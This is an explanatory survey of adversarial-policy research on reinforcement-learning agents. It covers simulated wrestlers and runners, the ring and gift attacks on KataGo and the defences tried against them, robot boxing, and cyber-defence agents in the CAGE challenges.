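A wrestler that falls loses at once, so the sumo adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the arena. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary wrestlers did. A rule change may also have contributed to the sumo results. The victims had trained under OpenAI's rules, which counted a game as a draw if a wrestler fell before its opponent touched it, so they had less reason to learn to avoid such falls. Gleave and colleagues counted these falls as defeats.

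Self-play had stopped short of equilibrium, since the adversary beat the runner far more often than the runner's self-play partner did. Gleave told the podcast host Filan (2020) that his team had also tried starting the adversary's training from an ordinary opponent that already played well, but that opponent did not improve. Only training from a random start found the weakness. The self-play pair had settled into a local equilibrium, in which small changes to either policy bring no gain but a very different policy can.

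### Blindfolding the victim

To find out how the adversaries won, Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent's movements from each victim. They left the victim's network unchanged but replaced the opponent's joint positions in its input with values typical of the start of a game.

The blindfolded runner beat the adversary in 99% of games, while the sighted runner had won 14%. If the adversary had been winning by physical obstruction, it would have stopped the blindfolded runner too, so the sighted runner lost because of how its network responded to the sight of the adversary. Against the ordinary blocker, the blindfold reduced the runner's win rate from about half to 22%.

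The win rates form a cycle. The adversary beats the sighted runner, which narrowly beats the ordinary blocker, which beats the blindfolded runner, which beats the adversary. Few people would expect such a cycle in a contest like football, where professionals reliably beat amateurs.

The Safe RL Team reproduced the blindfold result in You Shall Not Pass, where the blindfolded runner won over 99% of games against the adversary. In the other games, their blindfolded victims mostly did worse against every opponent. The team attributes this difference from Gleave and colleagues' results to how the blindfold was implemented. Some of the hidden numbers give the opponent's position relative to the victim, so they would normally change as the victim moves. The team held these numbers fixed, whereas by their account Gleave and colleagues updated them. The blindfold test is therefore most convincing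 for You Shall Not Pass.

### Inside the victim's network

The blindfold test shows that the victim loses because it sees the adversary, but not whether what it sees is out of distribution. To test this, Gleave and colleagues recorded 128 activations (the numbers produced by the network's internal units) at each of 20,000 steps against an ordinary opponent, and fitted a statistical model of which combinations were normal. They then used the model to score the activations that other opponents produced.

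The adversary produced the least likely activations. An opponent that moved at random produced activations only slightly more likely, yet it won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo Humans. Unfamiliarity alone therefore does not explain the defeats. The victims could handle most unfamiliar behaviour, but not the particular kind the adversary had learned.

Gleave's best guess, in the interview with Filan, is that victims learn responses that help against ordinary opponents but go wrong when exaggerated. For example, a kicker might adjust its step to the direction the goalkeeper faces. A goalkeeper in an extreme posture could then make the kicker adjust so much that it loses its balance. This would explain why the victims withstood random pushes in OpenAI's tests but fell over when they observed an opponent on the ground. Nobody had confirmed the mechanism at the time of the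 interview.

In their slides, the researchers suggest watching for unusual activations as a possible defence. But in their sumo experiments, ordinary wrestlers from other training runs produced activations as unlikely as those the random opponent produced, so an alarm tuned to catch adversaries might go off in normal play.

### How much of the opponent the victim sees

If an adversary wins by changing what the victim observes, it should do better when the victim observes more of it. Gleave and colleagues compared two sumo games, where a wrestler receives 24 numbers describing a humanoid opponent's joints but only 15 describing an ant's. The attack did far worse in Sumo Ants. In the Safe RL Team's replication, ant victims won 60% to 71% of games against adversaries, about as many as against random and motionless opponents.

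Ants also have four legs and a low centre of mass, so they are harder to topple regardless of what they see. Gleave acknowledged this in the interview and agreed that a match between an ant and a humanoid would help distinguish between the two explanations.

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, ran a cleaner test in Simple Push, a game in which one agent knows which of two landmarks is the real target and the other has to work it out. The attack failed in the original game but succeeded after they added a channel through which each agent could send one of 50 tokens to the other, even though the channel did not change how the agents moved. They also found adversaries in a version of the grid-based laser tag game, but some victims there resisted attack, so the number of observed dimensions is only part of the explanation.

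Extra information can hurt a trained network, though it never hurts an ideal reasoner, which can ignore whatever does not help. The network learns to use whatever helped during training, so each additional input an opponent controls gives the opponent another way to influence it.

### Retraining against the adversary

The obvious fix is to train the victim against the adversary. Gleave and colleagues tried two versions of this in You Shall Not Pass.

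A runner that Gleave and colleagues trained only against the adversary learned to beat it about 90% of the time but forgot how to play against the ordinary blocker. Wu, Guo and colleagues found the same when they retrained a victim against their own adversary. Gleave and colleagues' second runner played half its games against the adversary and the rest against the ordinary blocker. It also beat the adversary about 90% of the time and lost less of its skill against the ordinary blocker, which won 57% of their games, roughly ten points more than before.

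The researchers then froze the retrained runner and repeated the attack. A new adversary beat it in 88% of games and the original runner in 76%. But the new adversary had to make physical contact, lying on the ground where it could trip the runner. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, takes this need for contact as a sign that retraining made the runner meaningfully more robust. Retraining did remove one kind of weakness, but on win rate alone the runner was as easy to beat as before.

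Czempin and Gleave tested whether training against a larger pool of opponents would give better protection. They trained laser tag agents against populations of 20 to 80 opponents, then measured how much practice a new adversary needed to beat them. Agents trained by self-play for 25 million steps lost to adversaries that had practiced for fewer than 15 million steps on average. Larger populations generally increased the practice needed but did not rule out attacks, and the results were noisy. Training against $n$ opponents takes $n+1$ times as much computation, and in Simple Push there was no significant gain beyond two opponents.

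Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, argue that a victim retrained against one adversary overfits to it. In their method, the adversary and the victim learn together but at different speeds, so that the victim improves its worst-case score instead of adapting to one attack. They prove that this converges to the most robust policy under their theory's assumptions, but the proof does not guarantee that a large network will reach that policy in practice. In a simulated sumo game, the method produced victims that were less exploitable than those trained by ordinary self-play.

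### Would such an opponent turn up by chance?

One objection to this research is that these opponents exist only because someone searched for them. If so, a robot that meets ordinary rivals is at little risk of failing this way.

The random and motionless opponents support the objection. They won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo Humans, and 30% to 50% in Kick and Defend, where a goalkeeper wins by default whenever the kicker fails to score. In the Safe RL Team's tests, all three kickers scored more often against a motionless goalkeeper than against the ordinary ones, so there is little sign that stillness confused them.

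The objection is weaker when the opponent has a reason to search. The attack needs only a desktop computer and the chance to play the victim repeatedly, and it may not need the exact victim. In the Safe RL Team's results for Kick and Defend, the third kicker won 18% of games against the adversary trained against it, and 18% and 17% against those trained against the other two kickers. This suggests that an attacker could practise on a similar robot, but all three kickers came from the same training method, so the results do not show that an attack would carry over to a robot trained differently.

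An adversary also need not look strange. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues limited the attacker's control, so that at each step it chose the opponent's action with probability $\epsilon$ and the opponent otherwise behaved normally. In their sumo experiments, such attacks won as often as unrestricted ones while looking much more like ordinary play. They also prove that the attack can lower the victim's expected total reward by at most

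$$\frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. This seems reassuring, since an opponent that rarely departs from normal play can do only limited harm. But with $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, the total reward cannot exceed 100, and the bound reaches 100 at $\epsilon = 0.005$. Once the attacker controls more than one step in 200, the theorem no longer rules out total failure.

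*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends these attacks to a third agent that is neither teammate nor opponent. It also found that making one member of a cooperating team act at random could severely increase the team's failure rate. Because teammates rely on one another, a faulty one can do damage without being trained to. But training a teammate to be as harmful as possible is less informative. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) points out that an adversary in a cooperative game learns to sabotage its own interests, which no rational partner would do.

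In response to the objection, Gleave says that a chance encounter is unlikely but possible, and that the attack is a useful test either way. OpenAI had evaluated its robots by the normal standards of the field and missed the weakness. In 2020 Gleave expected programs that look several moves ahead, such as AlphaGo, to be much harder to attack, but the same method later beat a superhuman Go program.

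### From simulation to physical robots

Searches can also find weaknesses in physical robots. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a search program, rather than a second robot, to find sequences of small disturbances that would defeat the neural networks controlling four-legged walking robots. Even controllers regarded as robust failed badly, both in simulation and on a real robot. The researchers then used the failures to improve the original policy.

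Training against an attacker protects a robot only if the attacker is good. *Keep on Going* (2025), which trains humanoid robots to withstand attacks, describes a "weak adversary dilemma". When the attacker's reward is the opposite of the robot's, the attacker may stop improving, and the robot then overfits to weak attacks. The paper proposes giving the attacker a separate reward for making the robot fail in unsafe ways.

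In *RoboStriker*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to reproduce about 30 minutes of motion data, recorded from professional boxers and doubled by mirroring. A second network then learned tactics by choosing among the movements the first could produce. It trained first against a stationary opponent, then through a form of fictitious self-play. In simulation, the finished agent won 95% of bouts against a version that had trained only on the stationary opponent. That training had left the weaker version unprepared for an opponent that fought back. The finished policy also ran on two physical Unitree G1 robots, which exchanged blows without losing stability.

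Yin and colleagues tested their agent against eight alternatives, none trained specifically to beat it. Their theoretical analysis treats the result as an approximate equilibrium but covers only opponents limited to the same learned movements. An adversary could not win by lying down, because a bout ends when anything but a foot touches the ground, but the kneeling wrestlers suggest that a similar rule still allows other tricks. *X-Box* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extended boxing to four types of humanoid with one shared network, and physical robots of two types fought without falling. The network won 97.6% of bouts against the best earlier method, but a high win rate against one rival also does not measure the worst case.

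*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the failure that Gleave and colleagues had exposed, in which a robot defeats itself. In its game, two four-legged robots race to reach each other's end of a small field, and a robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained a safety filter, which replaces dangerous actions with safer ones, against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the robot to play with the filter on, so that its tactics developed around the filter's corrections.

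The strongest opponent in their test pool won 11 percentage points more games than it lost against this robot. The corresponding margins against robots trained by eight other methods were 54 to 75 points. Adding the filter to already trained robots made them safer but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points in this game, which suggests that the benefit came from training with the filter. The pool consisted of robots trained by the nine methods, and Wu, Yang and colleagues did not freeze the winning robot and train a new adversary against it. The 11 points are therefore a lower bound on how badly it can be beaten, and the true margin may be much larger. OpenAI's runner had similarly looked about even with its ordinary blocker until someone trained a blocker to beat it.

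The researchers also tested real robots on a field against a person whose tactics they had not met in training. Each method had ten trials as attacker, trying to reach a line, and ten as defender. The robot trained with the filter succeeded in seven of ten trials in each role, and the next best succeeded in five and six. Other robots fell, ran out of bounds or hit the person, and one method broke a safety rule in all ten of its attacks.

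No one had searched for a strategy to trigger these failures, which is some evidence that an ordinary determined opponent can cause them. But the weakest method had already broken safety rules in more than half of its simulated games, and the researchers did not test the physical robots against a familiar opponent for comparison. Some of the failures may therefore have come from poor training or from differences between the simulator and the real field.

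## Superhuman Go programs beaten by a weak opponent

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary that won 97% of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary plays so badly that beginners can beat it. Lack of skill might explain why OpenAI's simulated wrestlers and goalkeepers, which were clumsy by human standards, lost to opponents that barely played. It does not explain the losses of Go programs, which are far better than any person and look many moves ahead.

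### How KataGo learns and searches

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a group that runs out of liberties comes off the board.

KataGo's neural network has two main outputs for a given position: a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. KataGo normally combines the network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations before each move. On each visit, the search follows promising moves to a position it has not yet examined, uses the network to estimate who is winning there, and revises the scores of the moves that led there. Wang and colleagues estimate that without search, the network plays like a weak professional, and that KataGo surpasses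 the best humans beyond about 128 visits per move.

KataGo learns through self-play. Its network learns to predict which moves the search will select and who will win. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better moves to learn from. Wang and colleagues attacked a June 2022 version that had trained on about 57 million games.

### Building the adversary

The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It had "gray-box" access to KataGo: it could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the network's weights. An ordinary tree search assumes that the opponent would choose the same moves the searcher would in its place. The adversary's search instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

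Wang and colleagues kept KataGo's weights fixed and started the adversary from random weights. The adversary would have learned little from losing every game, so they first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo. As it began to win, they moved it to stronger versions and then gradually increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

The first adversary exploited a loophole in the scoring. Under the computer rules that KataGo used, the game ends when both players pass, and an area counts for neither player if it contains enemy stones, even ones certain to be captured. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones elsewhere. KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and passed. The adversary then passed too and won. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training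 KataGo.

Much simpler opponents could use the same loophole. A KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through training lost every game to a script that played random legal moves. But four visits of search made KataGo much harder to beat this way, and the first adversary could not beat the June 2022 network when that network used 32 visits of search.

The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while its moves could still affect the result. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this patched version, so they repeated the training against it and obtained a second adversary with a different strategy. The second adversary also beat the original, unpatched KataGo:

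| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last two figures each come from only 50 games, so they could be off by more than ten points either way. Even so, KataGo lost most of its games at 10 million visits, a setting at which it takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

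Training the second adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo and less than 2% as many games. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much computation as KataGo, won 94% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

### A ring of stones

The second adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a group that loops around and connects to itself, which Wang and colleagues call a cyclic group.

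In a typical game, the adversary plays poor moves from the start, and KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. Around move 20, the adversary places four stones in a small square that looks dead. KataGo surrounds them with stones that join into a ring. From move 74, the adversary takes over a hundred moves to encircle the ring from outside. KataGo could still save the ring until move 189, and Wang and colleagues think that even someone who had played for only a few months might find the right move. KataGo plays elsewhere, loses the whole ring, and loses the game.

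In most of the adversary's wins, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

A researcher who was a Go novice beat the adversary as both black and white. After more than 2,300 online games against the public, the adversary ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. It may have lost some of its games against people because it predicted their moves with KataGo's network, but the researchers doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much. The results therefore form a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and novices beat the adversary.

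### People and other programs

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to use the strategy without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a public Go server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. He beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 search visits per move.

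Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against a third program, ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program, and the adversary was predicting their moves with a different network from the ones they used. Other people have since used the ring strategy to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. Timbers and colleagues had separately trained an adversary against a copy of DeepMind's AlphaZero. It won 90% of games when AlphaZero did not search and 65% when AlphaZero searched with 800 visits. Wang and colleagues could not establish whether AlphaZero was superhuman at 800 visits.

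### Three attempts at a defence

The ring strategy is easy to explain to a novice, so it seems a superhuman program should be able to learn to avoid it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each.

| Defence | New adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, relative to the program's |
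|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Chosen positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Chosen positions, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Chosen positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Ring, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
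| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

KataGo's developer, David Wu, introduced the first defence. From December 2022, he started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-picked positions in which a ring was in danger, and he later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo that searched just 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

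The same thing happened twice more against the December 2023 network, when Tseng and colleagues trained a new ring adversary and another that used a different trick, the gift attack. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one back. The rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

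Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the gift adversary's win rate fell from 91% to zero and the ring adversary's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring adversary, starting from an older one, and it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. The extra training took less than 1% of the compute used to train the KataGo network, or 9% including the older adversary's training.

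The second defence automated this contest. In each of nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. At 256 visits, each new KataGo soon beat the adversary it had trained against more than 95% of the time, though it rarely reached 100%. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but a ninth adversary won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

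To test the final KataGo against new attacks, the researchers trained two more adversaries that had never played the intermediate versions. These won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The repeated training therefore largely protected KataGo when it also searched deeply. It also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary games, where the 2022 network beat the retrained one 66% of the time when both used 4,096 visits.

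For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from nearby points on the board. The new program used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. At high search settings, it played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. The adversary's compute looks large relative to the new program's because that program had trained only briefly by KataGo's standards.

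Tseng and colleagues also measure how much training an attacker needs, as Timbers and colleagues had suggested, and express it as a fraction of the compute used to train the target program. A copy of the program would win half its games against the original, so the fraction needed for a 50% win rate cannot exceed 1. The result in the table shows that this fraction is at most 0.09 for the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

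By another measure, a program fails if a person of ordinary skill, taking over at the right moment, could reliably have done much better. All the defended programs failed, because an amateur can almost always save the ring by capturing the stones inside it.

### Why search did not remove the weakness

More search does help KataGo. Wang and colleagues took ten positions from games it had lost, each from the last point at which it could still have won. At 1,600 visits, the setting used in those games, KataGo's top move was a losing one in all ten positions, but at 500,000 visits it was a winning one in eight.

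But those games came from an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained against KataGo at no more than 256 visits. The finished adversary trained against much deeper searches and set longer traps. KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture came an average of 8.4 moves beforehand, compared with 6.4 for the earlier version. Those two extra moves matter because the number of possible continuations multiplies with each move. If a search considers three options at every turn, looking two moves further takes nine times as many visits. Even with a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five positions that the researchers took from games it had lost at a million visits per move.

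The search also uses the network to select which moves to explore and to score the positions they reach. If the network scores positions as though a doomed ring were safe, the search is likely to give few visits to moves that might rescue it.

### Competing explanations

According to Wu, the network counts liberties by passing information from each stone to its neighbours. In a ring, the information travels round to its starting point, and the network has no way to detect that it has returned. It therefore counts the same liberties several times and greatly overestimates how safe the ring is.

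There is good evidence that the ring itself matters. When Wang and colleagues changed a stone or two to open the ring, without changing the best move or the safety of any group, KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. The edit mainly affected a few channels (sets of units that cover the whole board) in the network's 26th layer, and training on ring positions affected the same channels. In the online discussion *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu adds that KataGo solves similar problems when no large ring is present.

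Convolution is unlikely to be the root cause, because the transformer was also defeated. It had seemed a plausible cause because each convolutional layer processes only a small area of the board. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the error, but theirs misjudged a ring of stones even on an 11-by-11 board, where information has much less distance to travel.

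Another theory is that the attacks push the disaster too far into the future for KataGo to detect. A commenter proposed this in an online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by FAR.AI, where several of the researchers work. Wu replied that those attacks, including the one on the transformer, still used rings. The two theories are compatible, since the ring explains why the network misjudges the position and the delay explains why the search fails to correct it. Neither accounts for the gift attack, which involves no ring.

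Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. Both sides in a self-play game share the same network, so if it rates rings as safe, neither side tries to capture one and the network does not learn that it can. Longer self-play training did not fix this. The last KataGo network before Wu added the ring positions had trained for six months longer than the one first attacked, and it lost all 50 games against the original adversary at 200 visits. The transformer program became more vulnerable to that adversary as its own play improved.

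But a lack of examples cannot be the whole explanation, because the defended programs trained on rings, and in the nine-round experiment they played many games against opponents that built rings. They learned to handle the rings they had met and then lost to rings with a different shape inside, although a person would defend against all of them in the same way. The programs may be learning to recognise particular shapes instead of learning a general rule. Every program the researchers attacked had learned through self-play with a neural network, so the experiments cannot show whether the fault lies in self-play or in neural networks generally.

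### Does it matter if the positions are rare?

Rings are very uncommon in normal play. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before their adversary did. The weakness may still matter in practice.

For someone who uses KataGo to analyse ordinary games, that is largely right. Weak play alone is not a danger either. Wang and colleagues tried scripts that played at random, along the edges, in a spiral or by mirroring KataGo's moves. None worked well against the 2022 network when it searched with at least four visits per move. Once the network was prevented from passing too early, the scripts hardly ever won, even when it did not search.

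As with the simulated robots, the argument is weaker when an opponent has a reason to look for the flaw. The researchers examined ten games that the adversary lost and found a ring, or a ring missing one stone, in all ten. How often rings occur therefore depends on who is playing.

Finding the strategy took thousands of GPU-days, but copying it takes far less effort. A player ranked 5 kyu, a middling amateur grade, reported using it successfully, according to the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*. Pelrine, playing by hand, also beat the December 2023 network when it played without search, in a game published on the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. An attacker does not need a copy of the target program, since people who learned the strategy from games against KataGo have used it against private programs.

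### KataGo since 2024

The May 2024 network is the newest that Tseng and colleagues attacked. They did not test the larger, stronger networks that KataGo began releasing that month. Those networks may resist the known adversaries, as each retrained version has, but testing whether the underlying weakness is gone would require a new adversary.

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost his first game against KataGo in a July 2026 match and then won two, as 권 (2026) reported in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… '인간지능' 희망을 봤다*. According to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), Shin received a two-stone handicap in the deciding game and had five hours, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. The handicap put him 18.5 points ahead, and he won by 11.5 after a quiet contest over territory. The match seems to be weak evidence of brittleness, since KataGo narrowed the gap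 in that game and nothing in that account suggests it suddenly lost a large group.

Changing the network may still help, even though the pure transformer failed. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests ResTNet, which mixes convolutional and transformer layers, against the ring adversary. Tseng and colleagues report that ResTNet beats a convolutional network of similar size in ordinary play and performs better on a set of ring positions, but remains vulnerable.

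Tseng and colleagues still think a fully robust Go program may be possible, because training against any one fixed attack takes little computation. In their nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, so faster ways to find attacks would let developers train against many more. They also suggest methods that build a varied pool of opponents, as league training does. Another of their suggestions is to have programs keep learning while an attacker probes them, so that the attacker has no fixed target.

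## Network defenders and drone controllers trained against one kind of attack

KataGo lost to opponents found through long searches for a weakness. Programs that learn to defend computer networks have also done badly against attackers that nobody trained to beat them, including some slower or clumsier than the ones they practised against. Most of the evidence comes from CybORG (the Cyber Operations Research Gym), a simulator in which a defending program and an attacking program compete over a network. CybORG hosts the CAGE Challenges, which are public contests for network defenders. According to the organisers' page for *CAGE Challenge 4*, the first contest opened in August 2021 and the second in April 2022.

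### The simulated network and its attackers

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the second challenge, where the network supports a factory. The network has 13 machines in three groups, or subnets: user computers, company servers, and an operational group whose server keeps the factory running. The attacker starts with control of one user computer, from which the defender cannot remove it, and tries to reach and disrupt the operational server.

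At each step the defender picks one of 145 actions. It can monitor the whole network, analyse one machine, set up a decoy, remove an intruder that does not yet have full control of a machine, or restore the machine to a clean state. Restoring always works on an intruder but costs a point. The reward for one step is

$$r = -0.1\,h - s - c - 10\,d,$$

where $h$ counts the ordinary machines under the attacker's full control (leaving out its starting point), $s$ counts the servers under its control, $c$ is 1 if the defender restores a machine, and $d$ is 1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server. A perfect score is zero.

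The attackers follow scripts. B-line starts with the layout of the network and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander has no map and tries to take over every machine in one subnet before moving to the next. A third script, Sleep, does nothing, which tests whether the defender leaves a safe network alone. A defender that does nothing for 100 steps scores about −1,134 against B-line and −972 against Meander.

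### Scores against the other attacker

*Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley and Highnam, 2024) describes the entry that won the first challenge. It contained one defender trained against B-line and another trained against Meander, and the team tested each against both attackers. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports the same test for the second challenge, with new specialists, over 1,000 games of 100 steps.

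| Challenge | Trained against | Score against B-line | Score against Meander |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | B-line | −10.80 | −61.05 |
| First | Meander | −38.52 | −7.06 |
| Second | B-line | −12.95 | −269.64 |
| Second | Meander | −24.91 | −17.71 |

In the second challenge, the B-line specialist lost about 21 times as many points to Meander as to B-line, although Meander is slower and starts with less information. The table can be read like the cross-play matrices from laser tag.

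The defender trained against Meander lost much less performance when it faced B-line. B-line takes nearly the same path every game, so a defender that trains against it sees little variety. Meander explores, so its defender has to learn about more of the network. But training against Meander did not guarantee a general defence. An earlier design, also trained against Meander, scored −30.39 against it and −123.91 against B-line.

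### Recognising the attacker

Teams had only two active attackers to prepare for, so they could avoid the problem by keeping both specialists and choosing between them. In the first challenge, Foley and Highnam's team trained a controller to make that choice at every step. The combination scored −11.01 against B-line and −5.84 against Meander, almost exactly what it would have scored if it had been given the attacker's identity.

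For the second challenge, Foley and colleagues replaced the learned controller with a one-line rule. If the attacker scans two different machines within its first four steps, it is Meander; otherwise, it is B-line or absent. They applied the rule once per game, on the fourth step, and it was right in all 1,000 test games. Kiely and colleagues found that entries with several specialists and a selector generally did best in the contest. The winner, from Cardiff University, also used a hand-written rule to pick its specialist.

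The contest tested defenders on the same scripts they could practise against, so a high score shows that the specialists handle those two attackers and that the selector can tell them apart. It is weak evidence that the defender would handle a third attacker, because the selector has to assign any new attacker to one of the familiar categories and may pick the wrong specialist.

King, Bowman and Huang (2025) showed this in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* using slower versions of the two scripts. At each step, the slowed attacker does nothing with probability one half and otherwise makes its usual move. The Cardiff defender's score worsened by up to 1,982%. The defender normally loses 16.6 points to Meander in 100 steps, so a decline of that size would mean losing about 346. Against the slow Meander, it chose the specialist for B-line.

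Slowness alone can cause this error under Foley and colleagues' rule. Meander has to find out which machines exist before it can scan two of them, so it needs at least three moves. If it skips each move with probability 1/2, its chance of making at least three moves in four steps is 5/16, so the rule would recognise a slow Meander in at most 31% of games.

King and colleagues' defender was a single network trained against both attackers. It scored −57.30 in the standard contest, slightly worse than Cardiff's −54.57. But it lost half as many points to the slow B-line as to the normal one, and it did about as well against the slow Meander as against the normal one, or slightly better. The researchers credit the way their network represents the computers and their connections as a graph. The comparison can't show that this is the cause, because their defender also had no selector that could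 choose wrongly.

Waiting longer before choosing a specialist would help against a slow attacker, but not against one that changes its behaviour. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026) describes RedSwitch, an attacker that starts as Meander and switches to B-line after a random number of steps. A selector that decides only once would keep using the Meander specialist after the switch.

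### A less efficient attacker

Defenders without a selector can also lose points to a less efficient attacker. In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) tested six of their own entries, including the one that came second, against RandomMeander, a variant of the Meander script. Meander never returns to a machine it has broken into, while RandomMeander picks its next machine at random and often wastes a turn on one it already controls. The table gives average scores over 1,000 games of 100 steps.

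| Defender | Meander | RandomMeander |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −972.43 | −794.00 |
| Acts at random | −566.41 | −428.16 |
| Simple restore rule | −192.62 | −175.22 |
| Vote among five groups of networks | −19.45 | −26.83 |
| Vote among seven networks | −19.81 | −26.34 |
| One network, trained on a sequence of settings | −18.24 | −24.68 |
| Similar, with a learned encoding of actions | −24.31 | −26.95 |
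| One network, trained on an even mix | −22.82 | −37.54 |
| One policy picks the action, another the target | −57.89 | −42.08 |

The three crude defenders did better against RandomMeander, as expected against a less efficient attacker. Five of the six learned defenders did worse. The exception had been the weakest of the six against Meander, and Wolk and colleagues suggest it had adapted less closely to the details of each script.

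The evenly trained network lost 64.5% more points, but its score fell by only about 15 points and was still far better than that of any crude defender. Unlike Meander, RandomMeander can retake a machine after the defender has removed it, so the learned defenders faced behaviour that was new as well as inefficient.

### Changes to the network

In most of these defenders, each input describes one particular machine. Wolk and colleagues tested how much the defenders relied on this by swapping four user computers with one another and, in a separate test, swapping two servers. The network was equivalent to the original, but some machines' operating systems and services no longer matched what the defender had learned. The second-placed entry's total score, summed over three game lengths and two attackers, fell from −57.1 to −166.2 in the first test and −172.3 in the second. Adding new routes between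 machines lowered it only to −71.2. The simple restore rule scored within a few per cent of its original result in all three tests.

King and colleagues also shuffled the numbering of every machine. The defender that had coped with unfamiliar, slow attackers now scored −1,950.72, hardly better than acting at random. It used a graph, but its last layers still relied on each machine being in a fixed position. Two other versions applied the same calculation to every machine, whatever its position, and their scores changed by less than 2%.

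The versions that treat machines alike can also defend networks of other sizes without retraining. In Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator, King and colleagues trained defenders on one random network of 40 machines and tested them on 50 new networks. Their best version scored 0.996 out of 1, while two older designs scored 0.17 and 0.20. In the CAGE 2 network, adding or removing one machine had little effect on that version's performance, but adding eight user computers made the network much harder to defend.

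Ramamurthy and Dhir argue in *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) that training on an unchanging network makes defenders overfit to its layout. In *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2024), Symes Thompson trained a policy that handles each machine as a separate item. It clearly beat a conventional neural network when training covered many layouts and matched it when training used only one. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) describes TERLA, a single trained defender that was reused on several parts of the CAGE 4 network that differed in size and layout.

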